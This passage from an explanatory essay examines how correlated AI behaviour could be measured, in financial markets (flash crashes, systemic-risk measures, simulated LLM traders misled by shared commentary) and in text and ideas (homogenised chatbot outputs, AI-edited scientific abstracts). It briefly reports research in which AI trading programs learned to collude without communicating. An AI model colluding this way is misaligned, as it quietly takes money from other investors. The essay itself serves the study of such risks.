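change in price = δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

The factor δ is large in markets where a small order moves the price a lot. Suppose 1,000 traders each buy or sell 10 shares at random. Most purchases and sales cancel out, typically leaving an imbalance of about 316 shares. If one faulty signal makes them all sell, the imbalance is 10,000 shares and the price moves about 32 times as far. Markets also have an equivalent of the relays that disconnect customers from a grid. American stock exchanges suspend trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% in a day.

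Market prices roughly add up the effects of individual trades, respond immediately, and are visible to everyone, but they have no known safe range. Engineers agree that a European grid should run at 50 Hz, whereas investors disagree about what a share is worth, which is one reason they trade. A 5% fall may be a mistake that many traders share or a correct response to bad news, and the price alone doesn't show which. The US rule that pauses stock trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% applies whether or not the fall is justified.

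### Losses that cancelled out in the index

In the second week of August 2007, several well-known hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost heavily in three days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, which buys shares that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well. It lost 6.85% between Tuesday and Thursday and made 5.92% on Friday. A fund with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of its own capital would have lost about a quarter of that capital by Thursday evening. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, fell about 3% on Thursday and ended the week higher than it started.

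Khandani and Lo inferred that someone had quickly sold a large portfolio, perhaps to raise cash, and that many other funds held much the same positions. These funds were *market-neutral*, meaning they bet on some shares and against others in equal amounts, so the direction of the whole market mattered little.

The index barely moves in such an event. Suppose the funds own shares in 50 of the 500 equally weighted companies in an index and bet against 50 others. To close these positions, they must sell the first group and buy back the second. If this pushes the first group down 5% and the second up 5%, the index doesn't move at all. But a fund with one dollar on each side loses ten cents, and a fund with four dollars on each side loses forty. Similarly, a surplus of power in Spain and an equal shortage in Poland leave the grid frequency unchanged while the lines between them overload.

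Grid operators can calculate the load on those lines because they know the network. In August 2007, an analyst who knew which shares the funds held could likewise have used the right combination of prices to track the losses as they grew. The prices were public, but the funds' positions were not. Somebody using prices as a meter for correlated AI trading would have to know in advance which positions the AI systems tend to take.

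### A crash that took minutes to see and months to explain

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 9% below the previous day's close, mostly within a few minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. This "flash crash" was immediately obvious, but the staffs of the responsible American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, did not publish their explanation until 30 September, nearly five months later.

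They traced it to one investor's program for selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to it by placing orders he never meant to carry out.

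In one respect, prices worked well as a shared meter that afternoon. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange detected the rapid fall and stopped trading for five seconds without having to identify the cause, and the price then began to recover. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices soon returned to their earlier levels and few institutions suffered.

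No one could identify the cause from the price, though, just as no one could identify the grid operator with the frozen measurement from the total control error in January 2019. The cause matters for preventing another fall. If one large seller moved the market, a rule about large orders may help. If fifty firms acted on the same flawed advice, the flaw remains after prices recover and can cause another fall the next day. Trade reports, which regulators expanded after the 2008 crisis, help much more in the first case than in the second, because they record who traded but not which AI model the trader consulted.

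### Why calm prices can be a bad sign

The conditions for a sudden crash may build up slowly, and prices can be misleadingly calm in the meantime. Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov described this *volatility paradox* in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). When shocks from outside the financial system become smaller, banks and funds borrow more. Their borrowing adds risk from within the system, so a crisis remains possible even when measured volatility, the typical size of price movements, is low.

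Consider a fund with $10 million of its own money and a common type of risk limit, under which a typical day's price movement may cost it at most 10% of its capital. If prices typically move 1% a day, the fund can hold $100 million of shares, mostly with borrowed money. If they move only 0.5%, it can hold $200 million. Now let prices fall 1%:

| | Volatile market | Calm market |
| --- | --- | --- |
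| Shares held before the fall | $100m | $200m |
| Loss | $1m | $2m |
| Capital left | $9m | $8m |
| Shares that the limit now allows | $90m | $160m |
| Shares that the fund must sell | $9m | $38m |

The same fall forces the fund to sell more than four times as much in the calm market. If many funds follow similar rules, their sales lower the price again and set off another round of selling. Grid frequency doesn't have this problem, because a steady 50 Hz doesn't encourage people to use more electricity.

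AI traders could create this sort of calm if they kept prices close to what shares are worth. Nobody has yet shown that they do this in real markets, or that other investors borrow more as a result, but each step is plausible on its own.

Prices may also stay orderly while AI systems do harm. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), has cited research in which AI trading programs in simulated markets learned to collude without communicating. Colluding programs could take money from other investors for years without causing a dramatic price movement.

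### How language models trade when their information is right or wrong

The most direct evidence on correlated AI trading comes from a simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). Language models made the trading decisions, and the researchers measured both how similar the models were and what happened to the market.

In the first experiment, seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. The team averaged five answers from each model to each scenario and split the resulting order into two parts. The *corrective* part is what the gap predicts. If a share costs $100 and the available signal puts its value at $120, a trader should buy, which pushes the price towards its proper level. The *non-corrective* part is everything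 else, such as a reaction to the trend or to a pessimistic analyst.

Agreement on the corrective part is welcome, so Ross and colleagues looked for correlation in the rest. They calculated it for all 21 pairs of models and found that it rose with the pair's general ability. A regression on ability and on whether the two models came from the same company explained 58% of the variation between pairs (R² = 0.58) when ability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It explained 47.5% when ability was measured by a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference.

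The non-corrective part of a single model's orders had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010, the floor that the formula for correlated errors predicts. The ratio implies a correlation of just under 0.5, so averaging over even a very large number of such traders reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

The link with ability is less certain than the R² values suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, and random scatter lowers a measured correlation even if the underlying leanings are the same. The floor depends on the correlation multiplied by the variance, and the regression by Ross and colleagues shows only that the correlation rises. They acknowledge that better reasoning may shrink the variance. The models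 ranged from a Llama with three billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a rather modest range for predicting how the strongest systems will behave.

The second experiment put models into a market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Each run mixed copies of one model with *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random, and the team recorded the *tracking error*, the average distance between the price and the true value. For all three models tested, the error fell steadily as copies of the model replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it placed smaller orders in response to the same gap between price and true value, so it corrected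 the price more slowly.

Every trader then received the same eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When these were generic and pointed in different directions, every order moved the price the right way. In the other version, the traders read in all eight pieces that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and that they should use a lower figure.

Suppose the price is 100 when the true value jumps to 120. A trader who believes the commentary concludes that the asset is worth about 92 to 96, and sells when it should buy. The share of orders in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet. When all the traders were AIs that had read the same wrong commentary, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders, who trade without any information.

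The experiment used a stylised market with one asset and only three runs for each condition. Real news seldom comes with instructions on how to trade, so the experiment may partly measure how readily models follow instructions in the text they are given. This weakness still matters if many trading agents read the same news feeds.

Comparing the two markets shows why a measure of correlation would not be enough either. In both, copies of one model traded alongside each other and acted on common information. A measure of how similarly they traded could be equally high whether they were correcting the price or distorting it. Which they did depended on whether the information was right. Ross and colleagues could tell because they had set the true value themselves, but no regulator knows the true value of a real share.

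Buying models from several companies would not have helped with the commentary. In the team's mathematical account, traders share some errors because they use the same model and others because they face the same surroundings, and mixing models reduces only the first kind. Ross and colleagues therefore call for auditing correlation across whole populations of models, in addition to testing single models. These audits would need to vary the information the models receive, because a test with accurate information would find only helpful agreement.

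### Two kinds of AI investor

Many automated traders are not language models. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared language models with *Q-learning*, a method that learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. Their AI investors held shares in a simulated mutual fund and decided whether to cash them in. As in a bank run, an investor may want to cash in because the fund's investments are bad or because others are cashing in.

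The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money together, even when the fund was sound enough that none had a reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, named after a cat that burns itself on a stove once and never sits on any stove again.

The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose leaving the fund always pays 0, while staying pays 1 in 95% of cases and −10 in the rest, for an average of 0.45. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the value of staying and, after each try, moves it part of the way towards the latest result. If the estimate is 1 and the learner moves it halfway, a single bad result takes it to 1 + 0.5 × (−10 − 1) = −4.5. This is below the 0 from leaving, so the learner leaves every time and gets no new results from staying that could correct its estimate.

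The language-model investors never withdrew their money when the fund was sound. They were less predictable when its condition was neither good nor bad, because they failed to coordinate, and some withdrew while others stayed.

This need not conflict with Ross and colleagues' finding that language models think alike, because the two teams made different comparisons. Ross and colleagues compared stronger language models with weaker ones, while Anand and colleagues compared language models with Q-learners, another kind of algorithm. Stronger language models can be more alike than weaker ones and still less alike than Q-learners. The tasks also differ. A trader can respond to a gap between price and value without thinking about anyone else, but an investor in a shaky fund has to guess what the others will do, and several answers are reasonable.

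The number of AI traders is therefore of little use for monitoring AI in finance. Two funds could both report that AI makes their decisions, yet one might pull out of a healthy market while the other stayed in.

### Two measures of systemic risk that use prices

Financial economists already knew that an index leaves out a lot of information, and after the 2008 crisis they developed better ways to use prices. CoVaR and SRISK are two of the best known.

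Both start from the fact that a firm can be dangerous to others without looking risky itself. The usual measure of a firm's own risk is *value at risk*, the loss that it exceeds only in the worst few per cent of cases, for example in one week out of twenty. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier's *CoVaR* is the value at risk of the whole financial system on the condition that a particular firm is in a given state. The firm's contribution is the difference between two such values:

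ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the firm is in distress − system's value at risk when the firm is in its normal state

If the system's one-in-twenty weekly loss is 4% when a bank is in normal condition and 9% when the bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 5 percentage points. To estimate it, an analyst needs a long series of market values for the bank and the system, with enough bad weeks to show how the two move together.

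*SRISK*, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle set out in a 2017 paper of that name, estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a crisis:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − expected fall in equity)

Here k is the fraction of its assets that a firm should be able to cover with its own capital, often 8%. The last term is the fall in the firm's share price that the analyst expects if, say, the market drops 40% in six months. Take a bank with $920 billion of debt and shares worth $80 billion, which is 8% of the two combined. If its shares would lose half their value in such a drop, SRISK is 0.08 × 920 − 0.92 × 80 × 0.5 = $36.8 billion. The calculation needs the firm's debt from its accounts, the value of its shares, and an estimate of how strongly those shares follow the market.

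SRISK comes closer to a shared meter than anything else in this section. It is measured in dollars, analysts can update it daily, and individual firms' shortfalls add up to a total for the system. But neither measure is likely to reveal a shared AI model before it causes trouble, because both use past prices to estimate how firms move together. If twenty banks adopt the same model in spring, their earlier returns will contain no trace of it, and their later returns may not either until something triggers a common reaction. The shared model is a latent exposure, like the data centres' practice of counting voltage dips.

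The measures also work best for companies with listed shares, which rules out most of the hedge funds that lost money in August 2007. And because they use market prices, they can make risk look low in calm times. To address this, Adrian and Brunnermeier built a forward-looking version that predicts a firm's ΔCoVaR from its size, borrowing and similar characteristics. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that occurred during the financial crisis. It did so by using data on the causes of risk as well as prices. An equivalent for AI would need data on which firms use which models, and for what.

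### What supervisors know about AI use

That information is scarce. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, reviewed possible indicators at the request of the G20's South African presidency. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), describes direct indicators of AI-driven market correlation, such as a measure of how AI models interact or stress test results, as "not currently available". The FSB had already noted in 2017 that such risks are difficult to monitor.

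It also found little empirical evidence so far that AI-driven correlation affects market outcomes. This is a reason not to be alarmed, but a weak one, because so few authorities collect the relevant data. In early 2025 the FSB asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data every year, and none more often. Only a limited number collected data on market correlation, and some of those just asked firms to rank herding against other risks.

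The answers authorities do get are hard to compare. Some firms that buy a model and adapt it call the result a third-party model, while others say they developed it themselves. A survey could therefore classify two banks differently even though they use nearly the same system.

In place of direct indicators, the FSB lists three types of proxy indicator, one of which is the number of institutions that use each common model or source of training data. This count would at least show where a flaw in one model could do the most damage. But if the result of Ross and colleagues holds outside their simulation, institutions divided evenly among five leading models could look diverse in the count and still behave alike. Kim and colleagues, who tested hundreds of models on exam questions, did find more shared errors between models from the same company, so the count probably has some value. It also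 misses cases where different models read the same misleading news, unless authorities also record news feeds and other data sources.

Another proxy is how much autonomy firms give their AI systems, since a person who checks each decision may stop a mistake that many systems share. Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. That figure is low, but it is a share of managers, not of the money they manage, and one very large manager can move prices more than a hundred small ones. Human approval also offers less protection than it seems to if people tend to accept what the system recommends. Cecchetti and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed advice they knew came from an AI even when it contradicted other information they had and went against their own interests.

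The remaining proxy, a statistical link between AI use and price behaviour, is the most ambitious of the three because it looks for effects in the market itself. The link is usually hard to interpret because firms adopt AI for their own reasons. If shares that attract many AI users are unusually volatile, AI may have caused the volatility, or volatile shares may attract people who like to use AI.

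### What happens to trading when ChatGPT fails

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao avoid this obstacle in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024) by studying ChatGPT outages. These outages have technical causes unrelated to the stock market, so they serve as a *natural experiment*, an accident that changes one thing much as a researcher would in a laboratory. If investors use ChatGPT to decide on trades, trading should change during an outage and return to normal afterwards.

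Trading volume fell during outages, and it fell more for companies that had just published news, which is when investors would most want help with reading. Returns also varied less, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading, since dealers widen that gap to protect themselves from people who know more than they do. The FSB mentions the study as an early example of a method that authorities could build on.

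The study shows that enough people use one AI service for its absence to be noticeable in market data, but not that they trade in the same direction. Suppose ChatGPT's users account for 10% of the trading in a share. An outage reduces volume by 10% whether they are all buying or evenly split between buying and selling, but it removes a strong net upward push on the price only if they are all buying. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to look at the balance of purchases and sales, or test whether different shares move together less when the service is down.

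Using outages as a meter has other limits. Outages are rare and short, and nobody can schedule one to take a reading. Some may happen because demand is unusually high, possibly on days when markets are also busy. The more users switch to a competing service during an outage, the smaller the measured effect, even if the competitor's model gives them the same advice. Outages also don't affect banks that run a model on their own computers.

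### The view from central banks

European officials now regard the difficulty of monitoring as a risk in itself. Cecchetti and colleagues listed eleven existing features of AI that could make financial crises more likely or more severe, and put monitoring challenges first. It was the only feature they linked to all five sources of systemic risk they considered, which range from excessive borrowing to a lack of substitutes for important services. They argue that complex AI models make developments in the financial system harder to observe. For example, indirect links between institutions may go unnoticed, and the lack of a replacement for a failed service may become clear only in a crisis.

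They also warn that traditional stress tests do not capture the effects of a shared model well. These tests often use a table of what each bank owes every other bank to trace losses from one to the next. Two banks that owe each other nothing have a zero in that table, even if the same faulty model values the loans of both. But the committee's report points out that this problem is older than AI. Risk managers read the same textbooks, and the four largest providers of risk-management software hold over half the market. Any measure of similarity between firms would therefore start well above zero, and an analyst would have to work out how much AI had added.

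Even so, Cecchetti and colleagues conclude, with qualifications, that existing tools can manage the risks from AI. They recommend adjusting capital requirements and automatic trading halts, and giving supervisors more staff and better computers. This is sensible, because trading halts and extra capital help whatever the cause of a crash. They help less against losses that cancel out in an index, and someone still has to decide how much capital to require.

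The ECB returned to the subject in November 2026 with an article by Weistroffer (2026), in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the article concludes that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, and it calls for better data on AI use. So a survey that sorted firms by what they do with AI could miss that a lender and an asset manager depend on the same model. In July, the International Monetary Fund had also asked regulators for better tools to monitor common AI exposures, according to Business Today's *AI could become the next financial shock*.

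A separate risk, a collapse in AI companies' share prices, could make market prices even harder to interpret. The ECB's financial stability review of November 2026 warns about the high share prices of these companies and the growing debt behind their data centres, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*. The shares could fall sharply because investors lose faith in the companies' profits, even if no AI system places an order. If AI traders then reacted to the fall in the same way, their sales would show up in the same prices on the same day as everyone else's.

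## Can growing sameness in text and belief be measured?

When chatbots make the same mistake about a medicine or a war, the error ends up scattered over web pages, reports, essays and private conversations, whereas a mistake common to AI traders at least affects a market price.

Growing sameness can cause two kinds of harm. *Informational harm* occurs when the available text and ideas become narrower or fill up with copies of one error. *Epistemic harm* occurs when many people come to hold the same mistaken belief or lose independent ways of checking it. Either can happen without the other. Scientists might all adopt the same adjectives without changing their minds. A million people might privately ask one chatbot whether a food supplement is safe and believe its wrong answer, while the published text about it stays as varied as ever. Researchers have mostly measured text, which is much easier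 to collect than beliefs.

### Better ideas that resemble each other

Neither harm is visible in a single text. In a series of experiments, Lee and Chung had people do creative tasks, such as thinking of a gift or designing a toy from everyday objects, with or without ChatGPT. Each participant submitted one idea. According to Penn Today, ChatGPT users' ideas were more original and useful than those of people who worked alone or with a search engine. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch then reanalysed the data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025) and compared the ideas with one another.

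Across five experiments, ideas were significantly less diverse when people used ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with somebody else's, and that nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas people had without ChatGPT were all different. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's, according to Axios' *Study* (2025).

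A collection of ideas can get worse even as each idea in it gets better. Suppose a toy company asks ten designers for one idea each, and each idea has a 20% chance of becoming a hit. If the ideas are different and succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Now suppose a chatbot raises each idea's chance to 30%, but all ten designers submit the same idea. The company's chance of a hit falls from 89% to 30%.

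The designers would have little reason to notice. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) compared ChatGPT with a deck of cards with prompts for creative thinking. Each person's ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but across the whole group, the ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike. PsyPost reports a similar result for models answering creativity tests on their own. When the researchers judged one answer at a time, the models did as well as the average person or slightly better on most tasks, but different models' answers resembled each other.

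*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student's prize essay, cites a preprint that pools 379 experimental conditions and finds that individual creative performance rose by 0.27 standard deviations while collective diversity fell by 0.86. These figures are second-hand, and the essay also describes the toy experiment as if only nine people had taken part, so they deserve some caution. Their direction agrees with the individual experiments.

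### How to count distinct ideas

Judging whether a collection has narrowed requires a number for its variety. Simply counting the different claims in it is a poor choice, because a claim that appears once would count as much as one that appears a thousand times. Ecologists have the same problem with species, and their solution is another kind of effective number. For correlated errors, the effective number was how many independent systems would give an equally variable average. Here it is how many equally common claims would give the same *Shannon entropy*, a standard measure of how evenly something spreads over categories:

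effective number of claims = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum runs over all the claims, and pᵢ is the share of claim i. With four claims at 25% each, every term −pᵢ ln pᵢ is 0.347, the sum is 1.386, and its exponential, the effective number of claims, is exactly 4. If the shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the terms add up to 0.588 and the effective number is about 1.8. The collection still contains four claims, but it is about as varied as one with two equally common claims.

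Taking the exponential of the entropy makes the numbers easy to compare. If a second source adds four new claims, each as common as the old ones, the effective number doubles from 4 to 8. The entropy itself would rise by only half, from 1.39 to 2.08.

The formula is simple, but its result depends on what is put into it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and saw two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models and had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. Some answers listed several metaphors, however. Among the 617 answers that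 gave only one, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was 1.9, so the measured variety depends on whether a list counts as one answer or several.

An analyst also has to decide when two claims are the same. Under a strict rule, they are the same only if each implies the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" are then two claims, because the first doesn't include the month. A looser rule merges them. Stricter rules give higher numbers, so effective numbers are comparable only if they come from the same rule.

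Equal-sized samples can also make two sources look closer in variety than they are. If we draw 1,000 claims from a narrow source and 1,000 from a varied one, we may find nearly every claim in the first but only the common ones in the second. Ecologists estimate how much they have missed from the number of species they have seen only once. By the same method, if 200 of the 1,000 claims appear only once, roughly 20% of the source's output consists of claims not yet seen. To compare the sources fairly, the analyst discards claims from the better-covered source until both have the same estimated coverage.

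Finally, an effective number of 1.9 for metaphors about time means little until we know which metaphors people would choose. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. If 85% of people would also choose it, the models are just repeating what they learned from us.

### How much alike are different models' answers?

The metaphor was only one example in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 requests that people had typed into a chatbot and that had no single right answer. They used 100 of these for their main tests, and each model answered each request 50 times. The team then compared the answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

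The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

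These figures look extreme next to the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs answered different requests. A blurb for an invented religion will naturally differ from a paragraph about oxygen in the atmosphere, whoever wrote them. Jiang and colleagues themselves call this comparison a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter one from the original team's data. They looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief:

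| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
| --- | --- |
| To different requests | about 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| To the same request, with any ideas | 61% |

The 61% is Jiang and colleagues' own figure, from a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The range in the row above reflects two ways of deciding which ideas are different. Answers with different ideas also exceed the threshold, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in the same sort of prose. But the models' answers exceed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity has another source.

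Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not settled whether the hivemind is real. The newer models they tested had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, close to that of the original models. When they labelled the original team's responses to the time request, the river appeared in 90.2% and the weaver in 3.3%. The responses had one dominant metaphor and many rare alternatives, so "two clusters" was the wrong description, but they still varied little. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

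To find out whether models give less varied answers than people, someone would have to collect people's answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but had to discard it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. Nobody has a reference value for the variety of text comparable to the power grid's 50 or 60 Hz, and getting one is becoming harder.

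The rare alternatives do matter for what can be done about the sameness. Jiang and colleagues consider changes to training an important part of the solution, since otherwise each user has to find settings that produce varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the labelling model could classify fewer answers, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A company could add such an instruction to its chatbot immediately, and the most common idea would appear less often, though the instruction might not add many new ideas.

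### Chatbots compared with a web search

Metaphors are harmless, so a more important test is whether models narrow the range of factual claims people come across. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and the team grouped the claims that implied each other. They equalised the samples' coverage as described above and calculated the effective number for each model and topic. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search.

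Every model was less diverse than the web pages. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample often covered less of what was available on the web. Larger models were also less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements.

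The trend over time is the best evidence against steadily worsening sameness. In three of the four model families (Qwen was the exception), newer versions tended to make more diverse claims than older ones, with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 bringing the largest single-generation gains. Letting a model consult web pages before answering also raised its diversity, by about 657 on a base of about 940. That gain could shrink if AI systems come to write most of the web, because models would then be consulting text like their own.

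The result also depends on which countries and languages the web pages come from. The team searched from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most from the added pages. For topics tied to eight other countries, the team checked whether the models' claims matched the English or the local-language Wikipedia. The English version was significantly better represented for five of the eight countries, and the local version for none. An average over all topics can therefore rise even when one country's account of its own history is still missing.

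This comparison may not reflect what readers see, because hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about democracy or asks a chatbot about it in 200 different ways. Most people read one or two pages, or ask one question, and see perhaps a few dozen claims. The variety of information across a population depends on whether different people see different claims. If everyone clicks on the first search result, a search engine could reduce that variety as much as a chatbot could.

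Diversity also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose that 60% of sources name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 40% name Sydney. The effective number of answers is 1.96, and it falls to 1 whether every source switches to Canberra or to Sydney. Measures of correlation between trading models have the same weakness. Some of the extra variety in web pages surely consists of mistakes, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be read together with factuality and relevance.

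When a question has a known answer, an analyst can count how often models make the same mistake. Much of what people ask, such as why a war began or what a good school looks like, has no known answer to check against. In those cases, the analyst can report that the range of answers has narrowed, but not whether anyone is worse off.

### Telltale words in scientific papers

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much published text AI has touched, using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. The team calculated from the trend in 2021 and 2022 how common each word should have been in 2024, then counted the excess, much as statisticians count excess deaths in an epidemic. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The excess words in 2024 were almost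 all about style, whereas those during the COVID pandemic had been about content, such as "remdesivir". By combining many of the 2024 excess words, the team concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

Subtracting the expected share from the observed one gives a figure that is too low. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in a related collection, where the earlier trend implied 33%. The excess is 17 percentage points. But models must also have edited some abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, and the subtraction misses those. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for this. Let β be the share of abstracts that a model edited, p the share of human-written abstracts with the word, and q the share observed. Even if every edited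 abstract contained the word, q could be at most (1 − β)p + β. Solving for β gives

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

The minimum comes close to the true share when the set of words is large enough that nearly every model-edited text contains at least one. Holzwarth and colleagues put the minimum at 89% of full papers by December 2025, up from 19% for 2023 as a whole. Authors used models more in discussion sections, where the estimate for a 255-word passage was 68%, than in methods sections, where it was 32%.

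This is the nearest thing to a shared meter for AI's effect on text. It covers a whole literature, anyone can recalculate it from public data, and it can track changes from month to month. But it measures how much models are used, so the same 89% would appear whether they had only corrected the grammar of sound papers or had put the same false statement into all of them. The convergence it shows can also be a benefit. Papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used to contain far fewer of these words than papers from English-speaking countries, but by 2025 they contained nearly as many. Part of this change probably comes from scientists getting help with a language that had held them back.

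This measure also becomes less reliable over time. Nobody can observe how people would have written in 2025 without language models, so the expected frequency is extrapolated from 2018–2022. If the human rate for "these" had risen to 40% instead of 33%, the estimate from that word would fall from 25% to 17%. People may pick up the models' vocabulary, and researchers have found early signs of this in spoken language. Others now avoid words like "delves" because they look artificial. These two effects push the estimate in opposite directions. Holzwarth and colleagues do not know which is stronger, but they expect both to be small compared with direct editing. Their results roughly agree with surveys of scientists.

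### Has AI narrowed science?

Scientists can write alike and still study different things, so the choice of topics has to be measured separately. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature later accepted, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and turned the papers into embeddings. They then measured the "diameter" of random batches, meaning how far a batch stretches across the space of topics.

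Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with each other 22% less than those that cited the same conventional paper, which suggests that many people work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. But individual scientists had a good reason to use AI, as each person did in the toy experiment. Those who used it published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations.

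Hao and colleagues define AI broadly enough to include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical methods decades older than ChatGPT, and their results for the period since 2023 are preliminary. The findings therefore cannot show that language models narrow science. The main explanation they found was that AI methods need a lot of data, which draws researchers towards questions for which data already exist.

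Even for AI in this broad sense, it is uncertain whether a narrower group of papers makes science as a whole narrower. Papers that share a method, such as electron microscopy, may cover less ground than papers that don't. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and they would narrow science only if they replaced work on other topics. If they were done in addition to other research, science could cover as much ground as before, or more. Hao and colleagues also found that the papers citing a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing a conventional one, and they note that overlapping work can help with replication. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), which discusses these results, calls the net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous.

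### From what people read to what they believe

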